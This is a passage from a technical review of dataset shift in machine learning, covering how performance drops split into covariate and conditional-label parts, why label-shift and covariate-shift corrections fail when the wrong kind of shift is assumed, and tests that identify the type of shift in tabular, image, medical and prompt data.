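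The appendix also counts pairs with drops above 5 points for a larger set of 22 settings, each with one source and usually several targets. In total, Y|X shift dominated in 280 of 350 such pairs, which is also 80%. But the row for accidents with California as the source lists 31 pairs, although there were only 13 target states. The next table leaves out that row and two constructed shifts.

| Comparison | All pairs | Drop above 5 points | Mostly Y\|X shift |
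|---|---|---|---|
| Income, between states | 200 | 69 | 67 |
| Moving, between states | 200 | 99 | 84 |
| Insurance, between states | 200 | 115 | 104 |
| Taxi rides, between cities | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Accidents, from Texas | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Accidents, from Florida or Minnesota | 26 | 18 | 5 |
| Insurance, between years | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Y|X shift dominated in 271 of these 317 large drops, or 85%. Liu and colleagues write that X shift was prominent only in shifts over time, but X shift also dominated for most accident pairs from Florida and Minnesota.

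These percentages describe large drops, which were not typical. In the three census tasks, accuracy fell by more than 5 points in only 283 of 600 pairs of states. The pairs are also not independent, since one unusual state can be the target for every source state.

The type of shift also depends on what distinguishes the two populations. Many researchers split datasets by sex and race instead of by place. Liu and colleagues took five such benchmarks, trained a model on the largest demographic group in each, and tested it on the smallest. They measured the model's relative regret, which is the percentage by which its error on the smallest group exceeds that of the best model for that group. If the two error rates are 30% and 20%, the relative regret is 50%. The relative regret was small in all five benchmarks, which suggests that the relation between inputs and labels was similar across these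 groups.

DISDE also counts label shift as partly Y|X shift, because a change in class proportions usually changes p(y|x). In the income data, 41% of people in California earn over $50,000, compared with 11% in Puerto Rico. Under pure label shift, everyone's odds of a high income would be about six times lower in Puerto Rico, so a person with a 50% probability in California would have about a 15% probability there. A large Y|X part is therefore evidence against covariate shift, but it does not rule out label shift.

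The percentages also depend on the choice of shared distribution and the model, and they can exceed 100%. If a change in p(y|x) adds 12 points to the error rate and a change in inputs removes 4, the Y|X part is 150% of the 8-point increase.

### Whether source accuracy predicts target accuracy

Earlier research had found a strong linear relation between models' accuracy in the source and in the target, called "accuracy on the line". If it holds, a developer can choose the model with the best source accuracy and expect it to do well in the target. In WhyShift, R² for this relation was 0.75 and 0.84 for the two source-target pairs in which X shift dominated, but between 0.04 and 0.51 for the other five. Source accuracy was therefore a poor guide to choosing a model under Y|X shift.

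The Y|X share does not fully explain the differences in R². The taxi data had the largest Y|X share and an R² of 0.51, while the accident data had a share of 60% and an R² of 0.04. The evidence for a strong relation under X shift also comes from only two pairs, one of them constructed.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) found a more optimistic result in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Across 15 prediction tasks and 19 types of model, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. Source accuracy and the change in class proportions together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy.

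The two results are compatible because Gardner and colleagues pooled different tasks, while WhyShift computed R² across models on the same task. Easy tasks tend to have high accuracy in both source and target, so pooling tasks produces a correlation even if source accuracy does not predict the best model for any one task. The change in class proportions also has only one value per task, so it mainly helps explain why accuracy drops more on some tasks than others.

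Covariate shift and Y|X shift can also change class proportions, so the 99% figure doesn't mean that these were label shifts either. Gardner and colleagues believe that almost all real shifts are unknown mixtures of changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y|x).

### Missing variables

Liu and colleagues suspect that Y|X shift is common in tables because tables often omit variables that affect the outcome. If c is such a variable, then

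p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|x, c) p(c|x)

A change in p(c|x) can change p(y|x) even if p(y|x, c) stays fixed. Suppose 60% of managers of a certain age who speak English well earn over $50,000, compared with 20% of those who don't. If 90% of these managers speak English well in the source but only 20% do in the target, the share of high earners falls from 56% to 28%. For a model whose inputs don't include English proficiency, this would be a large Y|X shift.

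To find out where such changes are largest, Liu and colleagues developed an algorithm with four steps:

1. Weight the source and target examples to represent the shared distribution, as in DISDE.
2. Train one model on the weighted source examples and another on the weighted target examples.
3. Calculate the absolute difference between the two models' predictions for each example.
4. Fit a small decision tree to these differences, and report the groups for which it predicts a difference above a chosen threshold.

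A large difference does not always mean that the deployed model has become worse. If the model predicts a low income for people whose probability of a high income falls from 40% to 10%, the difference is 30 points, but it makes fewer errors on them.

When applied to California and Puerto Rico, the algorithm singled out college-educated women over 30 who worked 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Liu and colleagues used this result to decide which new data to collect. They trained five types of model on 20,000 Californians, then added labelled data on 250 people from Puerto Rico, chosen either at random or from this group. Adding people from the group improved accuracy more than adding people at random.

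The experiment does not show that the method saves labels overall, because finding the region also requires labelled target data, and the researchers had 4,000 target examples. XGBoost tended to overfit small target samples, so they used a random forest instead. They describe the case study as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

The region also suggested a missing variable, English proficiency, because jobs in these fields often depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. Liu and colleagues added this variable from the census, which reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy in California hardly changed, so a developer who judged inputs only by their effect on accuracy there would have had little reason to include it.

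A model trained in California can learn that people with weak English earn less, and then predict low incomes for many Puerto Ricans. These predictions will often be right when incomes are low, whatever the cause, so their accuracy does not prove that language explains the lower incomes in Puerto Rico.

The same variable did not significantly help in South Dakota. In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report a drop of 9.9 points there, 65% of it from Y|X shift. So different missing variables can matter for different targets, even when the source and the task are the same.

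### Larger studies of the same kind

In October 2024, Zeng, Liu and colleagues extended the analysis to 7,650 source-target pairs in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They used WhyShift's three census tasks, with data from the states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. One of these areas was missing, which left 51 × 50 = 2,550 pairs per task. They concluded that the shifts were mainly Y|X shift.

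The study gives no overall percentage, and its plots show only the 500 pairs per task with the largest Y|X parts. This selection makes Y|X shift look dominant even if it is modest in the other pairs. The study also shares researchers, datasets and the decomposition method with WhyShift, so it is not an independent replication.

Zeng and colleagues' adaptation experiments provide some indirect support for the decomposition. They turned each row of a table into text, used a language model to convert the text into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on these numbers. They then trained the network further on 32 labelled target examples. For health insurance, this further training raised the F1 score by an average of 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the strongest Y|X shift, but by only 1.2 points across all pairs. This is the expected pattern, because target labels should help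 most where p(y|x) has changed most. But pairs with strong Y|X shift probably also had larger performance drops, which left more room for improvement. The experiment used another 32 labelled target examples to choose each model's settings.

Liu and colleagues revised their study in August 2025. The new version covers eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 model configurations, and Y|X shift is still the most common type. The number of pairs rose by only three, so the revision adds more evidence about methods than about how common each type of shift is.

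### Images, text and medical data

Liu and colleagues expect X shift to dominate in images and text, because the pixels or words usually contain most of the information needed to label them. If 98% of people would label a photo "dog" wherever they live, an unrecorded variable can hardly change p(y|x). WhyShift contains only tabular data, so it does not test this.

The argument is weaker when labels are noisy or the input is ambiguous. For example, the seven annotators who outlined multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans did not always agree, so a change of annotator can change the labels for the same images.

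WhyShift also contains no medical data. TableShift has seven medical tasks, in which accuracy fell by 3.4 to 6.3 points. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care lost 6.3 points on patients with different types of insurance. Gardner and colleagues selected tasks with a significant change in accuracy, so these figures do not describe medical models in general. They did not divide the drops by type of shift.

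Separating the kinds of shift can be difficult. In a task that predicts high blood pressure, the source and target patients fall into different body mass index categories. If the model uses body mass index as an input, the source and target data do not overlap, and DISDE cannot compare them.

Medical cases suggest that the mix of changes in the inputs and in p(y|x) varies. Both changes harmed the readmission model when it moved to a hospital for mostly disadvantaged patients, whereas another model performed worse on heart failure patients mainly because the inputs differed. The COVID-19 epidemic also produced a mixed shift. These cases are too few to establish which mix is most common in medicine.

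### Whether covariate shift predicts the remaining shift

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) examines whether the size of the change in the inputs indicates how much p(y|x) has changed, which would help analysts who have no target labels. The data come from large replication projects in which researchers at different sites repeated the same experiments, and cover 25 hypotheses and 680 studies at 65 sites.

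Adjusting for participants' recorded characteristics did not remove the differences in results between sites. Jin and colleagues also cite earlier work by Lu and colleagues, in which such characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences. WhyShift, using different data and methods, also found that covariate shift is rarely the whole explanation.

However, the size of the covariate shift was still informative about the size of the shift that the recorded characteristics left unexplained. Jin and colleagues standardized both shifts, measuring each relative to how much the quantity normally varies. For example, if average age differs by 3 years between two sites and individual ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, the standardized difference is 0.3. After standardization, the unexplained shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift.

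This may be because sites differ in many small, unrelated ways, which affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics to a similar extent. An analyst could then use the measured covariate shift to decide how much uncertainty to add to a prediction for a new site.

The pattern cannot hold for every shift. If doctors narrow the definition of pneumonia, p(y|x) changes while the X-rays stay the same, so a bound based on the X-rays would be zero. Repeated experiments may also be more alike than the populations on which a model is deployed, because researchers follow the same procedure at every site.

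### Changing prompts to language models

A language model's inputs are the prompts people write. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how prompts differed across periods, groups of users and locations. They constructed 192 comparisons from the English prompts in WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024.

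They trained each of three base models on each of 27 sets of prompts and responses, which gave 81 models. Each comparison was between a model trained on source data, such as prompts from California, and a reference model trained on data matching the target, such as prompts from Tokyo. Both models answered the same 100 target prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

Seegmiller and Preum measured the shift with several statistics, including MAUVE, which compares two collections of text and is close to 1 when they are similar. Random samples of the prompts had an average MAUVE of 0.96.

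| What differed | MAUVE | Source model lost | Source model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum report an average loss rate of 73%, which is the share of these contests that the source model lost, not a 73% drop in accuracy. Over time, the source model lost only slightly more often than it won, although the gap tended to grow as its training data aged.

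Prompts differed less between user groups than over time, yet the source model lost about twice as often in the user-group comparisons, so the size of the change in prompts does not explain the results by itself. One likely reason is that in the comparisons over time, the reference model was trained on data from all months up to the target month, including those the source model was trained on. This made the two models more alike than in the other comparisons.

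Seegmiller and Preum describe the change as a covariate shift, but they measured only the prompts and did not test whether the best response to a given prompt had changed. The training responses came from several OpenAI models. If the mix of models differed between periods, groups or locations, the same prompt could have had a different kind of response. Some of the losses could therefore reflect a Y|X shift, which statistics on the prompts cannot detect.

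## Corrections that do not fit the shift, from 2023

Many shifts in real data mix more than one type, but each standard correction assumes a single type. A correction based on the wrong assumption can leave a model less accurate than no correction at all.

### A new scanner mistaken for an outbreak

Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have a disease, and a classifier flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Of 1,000 patients, it flags 80 who are ill and 90 who are healthy, or 17% in total. The hospital then buys a new scanner, and its images double the false positive rate to 20%. The classifier now flags 80 ill patients and 180 healthy ones, or 26%, although the disease is no more common than before.

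An analyst who assumes label shift puts the new share of flagged patients into the confusion-matrix formula, along with the old error rates:

(0.26 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 22.9%

If 22.9% of patients were ill, the odds of disease would have risen from 0.111 to 0.296, so the analyst multiplies every patient's odds by 2.67. This raises a flagged patient's estimated probability of disease from 47% to 70%, but the true probability has fallen to 31%, because 180 of the 260 flagged patients are healthy.

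If the disease had really spread to 22.9% of patients and the scanner had stayed the same, the classifier would also have flagged 26% of all patients, and the same correction would have been right.

| Probability of disease | Flagged patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Without a correction | 47% | 2.4% |
| With the label shift correction | 70% | 6.2% |
| Truth if only the scanner changed | 31% | 2.7% |
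| Truth if prevalence rose to 22.9% | 70% | 6.2% |

Suppose the hospital treats everyone whose probability of disease is above 50%. If only the scanner changed, the correction makes the hospital treat 180 healthy people in every 1,000 patients. If the disease spread, about 183 flagged patients who are ill go untreated without the correction.

With 1,000 patients, the estimate of 22.9% has a standard error of 2 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 27% and excludes the true 10%. A larger batch would not reveal the mistake, because it would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

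### Weighting that misses a change in the labels

Correcting for covariate shift can cause the reverse error. In the age example, weighting the source patients to match the new ages predicts an error rate of 12.5%, but the true rate is 20% because the model has also become less accurate at every age. A hospital that tolerates up to 15% would keep using the model. Retraining on the weighted data would not help either, because those patients' labels still reflect the old relation between inputs and illness.

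A correction that uses only the model's predictions can fail even when covariate shift holds. Suppose a classifier flags both faint and dense shadows, and 40% of patients with a faint shadow are ill, compared with 80% of those with a dense one. If the two kinds are equally common among flagged source patients, 60% of those patients are ill. If three quarters of flagged target patients have dense shadows, 70% are ill, although the risk for each kind of shadow has not changed. Tasche concludes that simple corrections based on counting predictions generally do not work under covariate shift. The analyst has to estimate the probability of illness from the full inputs, which is harder.

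### Estimating class proportions when more has changed

González and colleagues measured such errors on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They trained classifiers on 5,000 reviews to recognize positive ones (four or five stars), leaving out three-star reviews. They then used the classifiers with six methods to estimate the share of positive reviews in samples of 500.

Saerens and colleagues' iterative adjustment for label shift did best overall when only the share of positive reviews changed. When that share changed by 50 percentage points, the method's average error was between 2 and 3 points, compared with about 17 for simply counting the classifier's predictions.

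Next, González and colleagues changed the mix of products. All six methods became less accurate as the mix changed, even when the share of positive reviews stayed the same. The table compares the errors, in percentage points, of Saerens and colleagues' method with those of averaging the classifier's probabilities, which is the correct approach under covariate shift if those probabilities are accurate. In the training data, 50% of reviews were positive.

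| Rise in the share of books | Averaging, still 50% positive | Saerens, still 50% positive | Averaging, now 75% positive | Saerens, now 75% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| 50 points | 1.4 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 points | 6.5 | 20.0 | 21.3 | 23.6 |

In the last row, the classifier was trained only on electronics reviews and tested only on book reviews. With the share of positive reviews unchanged, the label shift correction was off by 20 points, much as in the scanner example. With 75% positive reviews, both methods failed. González and colleagues call the combined change a mixed covariate shift, but p(y|x) changes too, because they raised the share of positive reviews within each product category.

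Another experiment changed only the number of positive book reviews. Most of the methods that correct for label shift did worse than under an ordinary label shift, but the two uncorrected methods did better. When the share of positive reviews falls, uncorrected methods tend to overestimate it. Here, the remaining positive reviews were mostly of electronics, and the classifier missed those more often, which partly offset the overestimate.

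Such cancellation can make a poor method look good. In a test where positive reviews rose from 50% to 75%, averaging probabilities underestimated their share by about 15 points. The error shrank when González and colleagues also changed the number of stars that counted as positive. They warn against crediting the method for this, since the improvement was accidental.

### Making source and target look alike

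Many adaptation methods are designed to remove a shift rather than estimate it. A domain adversarial neural network (DANN) learns features that help classify the labelled source examples but do not let a domain classifier distinguish source from target. The aim is for a classifier that works on the source features to work on the target too.

This causes errors when class proportions differ. Suppose half the source photos show cats and half show dogs, while 80% of the target photos show cats. If the features have the same distribution in both sets, a classifier using them must predict "cat" equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore predicts "cat" for half the target photos and misclassifies at least 30% of all target photos. For any classifier using these features, the source and target error rates must add up to at least 30%.

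Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a lower bound that also covers features that are only partly aligned:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)²

D_labels is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the class proportions of source and target, and D_features is the distance between their feature distributions. The bound applies when D_labels is at least as large as D_features, and it is often loose. For the cats and dogs, with perfectly aligned features, it guarantees only that the combined error is at least about 4%, although the direct calculation gives 30%.

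Alignment can fail even if the class proportions are equal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. The rule "predict 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no errors on either. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns them, so both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But inputs in the upper half now have label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, and the lower half is the reverse, so any classifier's two error rates add up to 100%.

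Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of handwritten or photographed digits with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations and then gradually fell. Accuracy on the source training data kept improving, so a developer who watched only source accuracy would not have known when to stop training.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that align features while minimizing source error "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ. That seems too strong for small differences. If 52% of the target photos showed cats instead of 80%, perfect alignment would force a combined error of only 2%, and a method could make up for that by correcting other changes in the images.

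### What alignment did to satellite images

Cai and colleagues used DISDE, their method for dividing a performance drop, to examine why DANN failed to improve a classifier that identifies land or building use from satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, and the two sets also had different mixes of world regions.

They compared DANN with standard training and applied DISDE to the features each network learned rather than to the raw pixels. The table breaks down the drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

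| Training | Features, source to shared | Labels given features | Features, shared to target | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

DANN reduced the part due to changed features from 7.4 points to 1.7, as its designers intended. But the part due to a changed relation between features and labels rose from zero to 5.3 points, and DANN was no more accurate on the target than standard training. The standard errors were at most 0.4 points, so chance does not explain the changes in the two parts.

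Both networks used the same source and target images, so the additional 5.3 points came from the features DANN learned. In making features similar across periods and regions, DANN probably also gave similar features to images with different labels. This fits Tasche's result that covariate shift can disappear when a representation discards information about the label. Cai and colleagues did not test whether differing class proportions caused the problem.

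### Thirteen adaptation methods on 560 shifts

Garg and colleagues found in RLSbench that some adaptation methods besides alignment also failed when class proportions changed. They started with 56 pairs of source and target data from 14 collections of images, text and tables. Class proportions differed little or not at all within each pair, so they resampled the targets to create changes of varying severity. They tested 13 adaptation methods on the resulting 560 pairs, training over 30,000 models.

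Adapted models were often more accurate than a model trained only on source data when class proportions stayed roughly the same, but often less accurate when the proportions changed severely. The exception was Noisy Student, which retrains a model on its own predictions for target examples.

Garg and colleagues then added two steps that work with almost any adaptation method:

1. During training, resample the source data so that all classes are equally common. Before each pass through the data, predict the target labels with the current model, and resample the target so that the predicted classes are equally common too.
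2. After training, estimate the target's real class proportions with a label shift method, and adjust the model's probabilities to match them, as in Saerens and colleagues' correction.

The first step lets the adaptation method deal mainly with changes within each class, and the second restores the class proportions. The two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class proportions changed a lot, but usually had an effect of less than half a point when the proportions did not change. Existing methods with these two steps also did better than three methods that other researchers had designed for this mixed shift.

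No adaptation method was best for every kind of data. On text, the best approach overall was to adjust the source-only model's probabilities and use no other adaptation. Choosing when to stop training by target accuracy instead of source accuracy changed results by about 2 points on images and 8 points on tables. Published results that use target labels for this choice may be too optimistic, since a developer without those labels could not choose this way.

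### Adapting a model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model as unlabelled target data arrive. BN-adapt recalculates the averages and spreads that a network uses to normalize its internal features. TENT also adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. In RLSbench, the accuracy of both methods could fall substantially when class proportions changed. This is likely because, when most patients in a batch are ill, for example, subtracting the batch's average features removes part of the evidence of illness. With the two additional steps, both methods often did better than all the others under the most extreme changes in class proportions.

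Later experiments have mostly tested one kind of change at a time. *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied batches that mixed several kinds of altered images, such as blurred, noisy and snowy photographs and, in harder tests, sketches and artistic versions. "Mixed" here refers to the variety of images, not to a simultaneous change in class proportions.

With a vision transformer, all seven existing methods tested improved on the unadapted model. With ConvNeXt, another type of image network, BECoTTA did worse than the unadapted model in all three tests. In one test, its average accuracy was 28%, compared with 54% for the unadapted model, and varied greatly between runs.

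Fan and colleagues found that different image alterations call for different changes to the model's parameters. Their method therefore learns several sets of normalization parameters and chooses one for each image at each layer. It raised the vision transformer's accuracy from about 56% to 67% on the standard test. But when they removed the part of the method that spreads images across these sets, accuracy fell to 26%, far below the unadapted model's.

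*Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) tested the opposite case, in which class proportions changed but the images did not. On ImageNet photographs, its method changed accuracy by less than half a point, even when the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Three other recent methods lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

These losses are much smaller than the failures in RLSbench, but the tests differ. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even the most common one made up only about 0.5% of the images. The experiment also used a vision transformer, which normalizes each image separately, so the other images in a batch cannot distort the averages. The photographs were unaltered, so the results do not show what happens when images and class proportions change together.

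Deployed models often encounter that combination, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), which also describes covariate shift as the most widely studied setting in test-time adaptation. Another survey, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), covers only covariate shift.

### When a rough assumption is good enough

Defenders of simple corrections can reply that no assumption holds exactly, and that a correction only has to be better than doing nothing. The Amazon reviews support this. When the share of books rose by 50 points and the share of positive reviews rose from 50% to 75%, label shift did not hold, but Saerens and colleagues' method was wrong by 3.1 points, compared with 11.3 points for averaging the classifier's probabilities without correction. When the share of positive reviews stayed at 50%, however, their method did slightly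 more harm than good.

The scanner example shows when to expect each result. In the next table, the new false positive rate and the true prevalence both vary, and the analyst either assumes that prevalence is still 10% or applies the label shift correction with the old error rates.

| New false positive rate | True prevalence | Corrected estimate | Error with correction | Error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
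| 11% | 10% | 11.3% | 1.3 points | 0 |
| 11% | 30% | 31% | 1 point | 20 points |
| 20% | 10% | 22.9% | 12.9 points | 0 |
| 20% | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 20 points |

The correction helps when the change in prevalence is larger than the error that the new false positive rate introduces. If the false positive rate rises only to 11%, the correction may introduce an error of about 1 point but can avoid one of up to 20 points. If the rate doubles to 20%, the correction improves the estimate only when the true prevalence is above about 21%.

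A correction can improve the estimate of prevalence and still make predictions for individual patients worse. In the last row, the true probability of disease for a flagged patient is 63%. The uncorrected model gives 47%, which is 16 points too low, and the corrected one gives 84%, which is 21 points too high. The correction would help a hospital plan how many beds it needs, but it would give a doctor a less accurate probability for a flagged patient.

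RLSbench shows a similar pattern. Adjusting the class probabilities improved accuracy when class proportions had changed severely, even though the images within each class had changed too. When proportions had changed little or not at all, the adjustment slightly reduced accuracy for BN-adapt, TENT and Noisy Student. Garg and colleagues note that the quality of the estimated proportions depends on how p(x|y) changes, and that nobody had yet described this dependence mathematically.

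Weighting by inputs can also be useful when covariate shift holds only roughly. In the age example, the weighted estimate of 12.5% is below the true 20% but closer to it than the original error rate of 8%. But in the toy pneumonia outbreak, weighting made the estimate worse because the change in p(y|x) offset the harm from the changed inputs.

An analyst with several source datasets can allow the label shift assumption to fail for some of them. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift*, estimate the target's class proportions from each source by finding the mix of its classes that most closely resembles the target inputs. They repeatedly discard the sources whose results differ most from the rest. The analyst must know an upper limit on the share of unsuitable sources.

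This could help a hospital that has data from 40 clinics, a few of which use unusual scanners. It would not help if the hospital's own new scanner were the unusual one, because its images within each class would differ from those of every clinic.

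## Identifying the type of shift in a new batch, from 2024

A hospital's share of flagged patients may rise because of a new scanner or an outbreak, and the right correction depends on which it was. If the new batch has labels, an analyst can test each part of the joint distribution separately. Without labels, any conclusion about the type of shift depends on an assumption about how the shift arose.

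### Five tests with target labels

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, presented DetectShift, which tests separately whether p(x, y), p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) have changed. It measures each change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has the advantage that the parts add up:

total = X part + Y|X part = Y part + X|Y part

A domain classifier trained on the inputs and the label estimates the total shift, and another trained only on the inputs estimates the X part. Class frequencies give the Y part. Subtracting the X part and the Y part separately from the total gives the two conditional parts. The exact values for the toy pneumonia model are as follows.

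| Part | Label shift | Covariate shift | Mixed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.223 | 0.131 | 0.164 |
| X | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Y\|X | 0.092 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Y | 0.223 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| X\|Y | 0 | 0.062 | 0.136 |

The X part is the same in every column and the Y part is always positive, so only the two conditional parts identify the type of shift.

DetectShift uses a permutation test to check for a shift in p(x, y), p(x) or p(y), shuffling which examples count as source and which as target. For p(x|y), it shuffles only among examples with the same label. It can't shuffle among examples with the same x to test p(y|x), because no two X-rays are identical. Instead, it trains a model of p(y|x), replaces the target labels with random draws from that model, and checks whether the real labels give a larger statistic than the random ones.

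The first four tests keep the false-alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size if the labels are discrete. The guarantee for the p(y|x) test is much weaker, because errors in the model of p(y|x) add up over the batch. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of being ill and the model predicts 52%. For a test at the 5% level, the guarantee allows a false-alarm rate of up to 21% with 100 target patients and 52% with 1,000, though the actual rate may be far lower.

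### Reading the tests together

Under label shift, the tests should detect a change in every distribution except p(x|y). Maia Polo and colleagues found this pattern when they changed the class proportions in two image collections and a set of food reviews, except when the change was very small. The other tests they tried missed the change in p(y|x). An analyst using those tests would have seen no change in either conditional distribution, and so could not have told label shift from covariate shift.

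A diagnosis of label shift or covariate shift therefore rests partly on a non-significant test result, which may only reflect a small sample. A Bonferroni correction, which would run each of the five tests at 1% instead of 5%, makes it even easier to miss a change in a conditional distribution and mistake a mixed shift for a simple one. It is safer to look at the estimated size of each part of the shift and its uncertainty as well as the p-values.

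In one experiment, the source was MNIST and the target was a mixture of MNIST and USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. The tests detected changes in p(x) and p(x|y) but not in p(y) or p(y|x), which suggested covariate shift. Weighting the training images by q(x)/p(x) then made a simple classifier more accurate on the target. The test sets had only about 300 images each, so the tests alone were weak evidence that p(y|x) was stable, but the gain in accuracy also supports covariate shift.

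The result was less clear for credit records from Brazil, where the label was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt in the next three months. From February 2020, changes in p(y) and p(y|x) made up a larger share of the total shift than before. Maia Polo and colleagues suspect that longer payment periods and lower interest rates during the pandemic caused this.

### Testing whether p(y|x) changed

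Other tests for a change in p(y|x) share DetectShift's difficulty. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) proved in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that when inputs and outcomes are continuous, a test that limits false alarms to 5% for every possible distribution has at most 5% power against any change. Since the same input never occurs twice, a single, extremely irregular p(y|x) could explain any difference between the samples. A useful test must therefore assume something more, such as that similar inputs have similar outcomes.

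Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, assume that a domain classifier can estimate q(x)/p(x) accurately. Their test has four steps:

1. Use part of the data to train two domain classifiers, one that sees only the input and one that also sees the label. Together they give estimates of q(x)/p(x) and of the ratio V = p(y|x)/q(y|x).
2. Take a held-out labelled target example and a batch of held-out source examples. Weight each by q(x)/p(x), and rescale the weights to sum to one.
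3. Add up the weights of the source examples with a lower V than the target example, breaking ties at random. If p(y|x) is unchanged, this total is evenly distributed between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat with other examples, and reject the null hypothesis if the average total is significantly below 1/2.

The average falls below 1/2 after a change because labels that have become more common have a low V. In the toy mixed shift, V is 0.67 for healthy patients with a shadow and 1.28 for ill ones. With 100 target examples, the average has a standard error of 0.029, so an average of 0.44 would be significantly below 1/2 at the 5% level.

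The test works only if the weights are accurate. In simulations where p(y|x) had not changed, the false-alarm rate was between 4% and 8% with logistic regression and neural networks. With random forests and batches of 50 source examples, the test raised a false alarm in 22% of trials with 200 target examples and in all trials with 5,000. These false alarms came from differences in the inputs that the weights had failed to remove, and larger samples made them more frequent.

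An analyst can check for this by resampling source data so that only the inputs change, then counting how often the test rejects. Hu and Lei resampled airfoil noise measurements this way, and the test rejected in 5 to 7% of trials.

Lee and colleagues compared 12 tests of p(y|x). The next table shows how often four of them detected a rise in the average outcome at a sample size of 2,000. In the "good overlap" case, every input lay in the same narrow range in both samples. In the other case, the averages of four of the ten inputs differed between the samples by one standard deviation.

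| Test | Good overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MMD with weights q(x)/p(x) | 100% | 9% |
| Hu and Lei's test | 100% | 69% |
| Generalized covariance measure | 93% | 70% |
| Conditional MMD | 100% | 49% |

The generalized covariance measure checks whether errors in predicting the outcome are correlated with errors in predicting which sample an example came from. It was among the best tests here, but in another simulation, where mainly the spread of the outcome changed, it detected the change in only 2 to 3% of trials with a sample size of 1,000. No test was best in every case. On superconductor data with 81 inputs, several tests raised too many false alarms when a linear model estimated the weights.

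*Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic, 2026) describes a test whose false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level for any sample size. The test requires the exact probability that an example with a given input belongs to the target. Researchers may know this probability in a designed experiment, but the owner of a deployed model has to estimate it, which removes the guarantee.

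Other successors give more detail about the change itself. *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) identifies the inputs at which the expected outcome differs. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) offers both overall and local tests. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) relates Hu and Lei's statistic to the average total variation distance between p(y|x) and q(y|x). For a label with two classes, this distance at a given input is the change in probability. In the toy mixed shift, it is 15 percentage points for patients with a shadow and 3 for those without.

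### Identifying the type without labels

Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method for medical images that uses no target labels. It distinguishes prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two:

1. Compare the classifier's outputs in source and target with KS tests, and compare image features with an MMD test. The features come from a network trained without disease labels. Continue only if at least one test is significant after a Bonferroni correction.
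2. Estimate the target's class proportions from the classifier's probabilities, assuming label shift.
3. Resample the source images to match the estimated proportions.
4. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ significantly, the answer is prevalence shift.
5. If the features still differ, compare the outputs again. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, the answer is a mixed shift. Otherwise it is covariate shift.

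The method needs both kinds of test because output tests detect changes in prevalence well but miss many scanner shifts. In mammography, with 250 examinations of four images each, output tests detected 25% of scanner shifts. Feature tests detected at least 80%, except when the features came from an untrained network.

The next table shows how often the method was right, averaged over shifts of different sizes. The mammography batches again contained 250 examinations. For retinal images, the "scanner" shifts were changes in the mix of three collections from different countries, taken with different cameras.

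| Shift | Images in batch | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner | 500 | 89% |
| Scanner and prevalence, retinal images | 1,000 | 100% |
| Scanner and prevalence, mammograms | 1,000 | 79% |
| Scanner and prevalence, chest X-rays | 1,000 | 77% |

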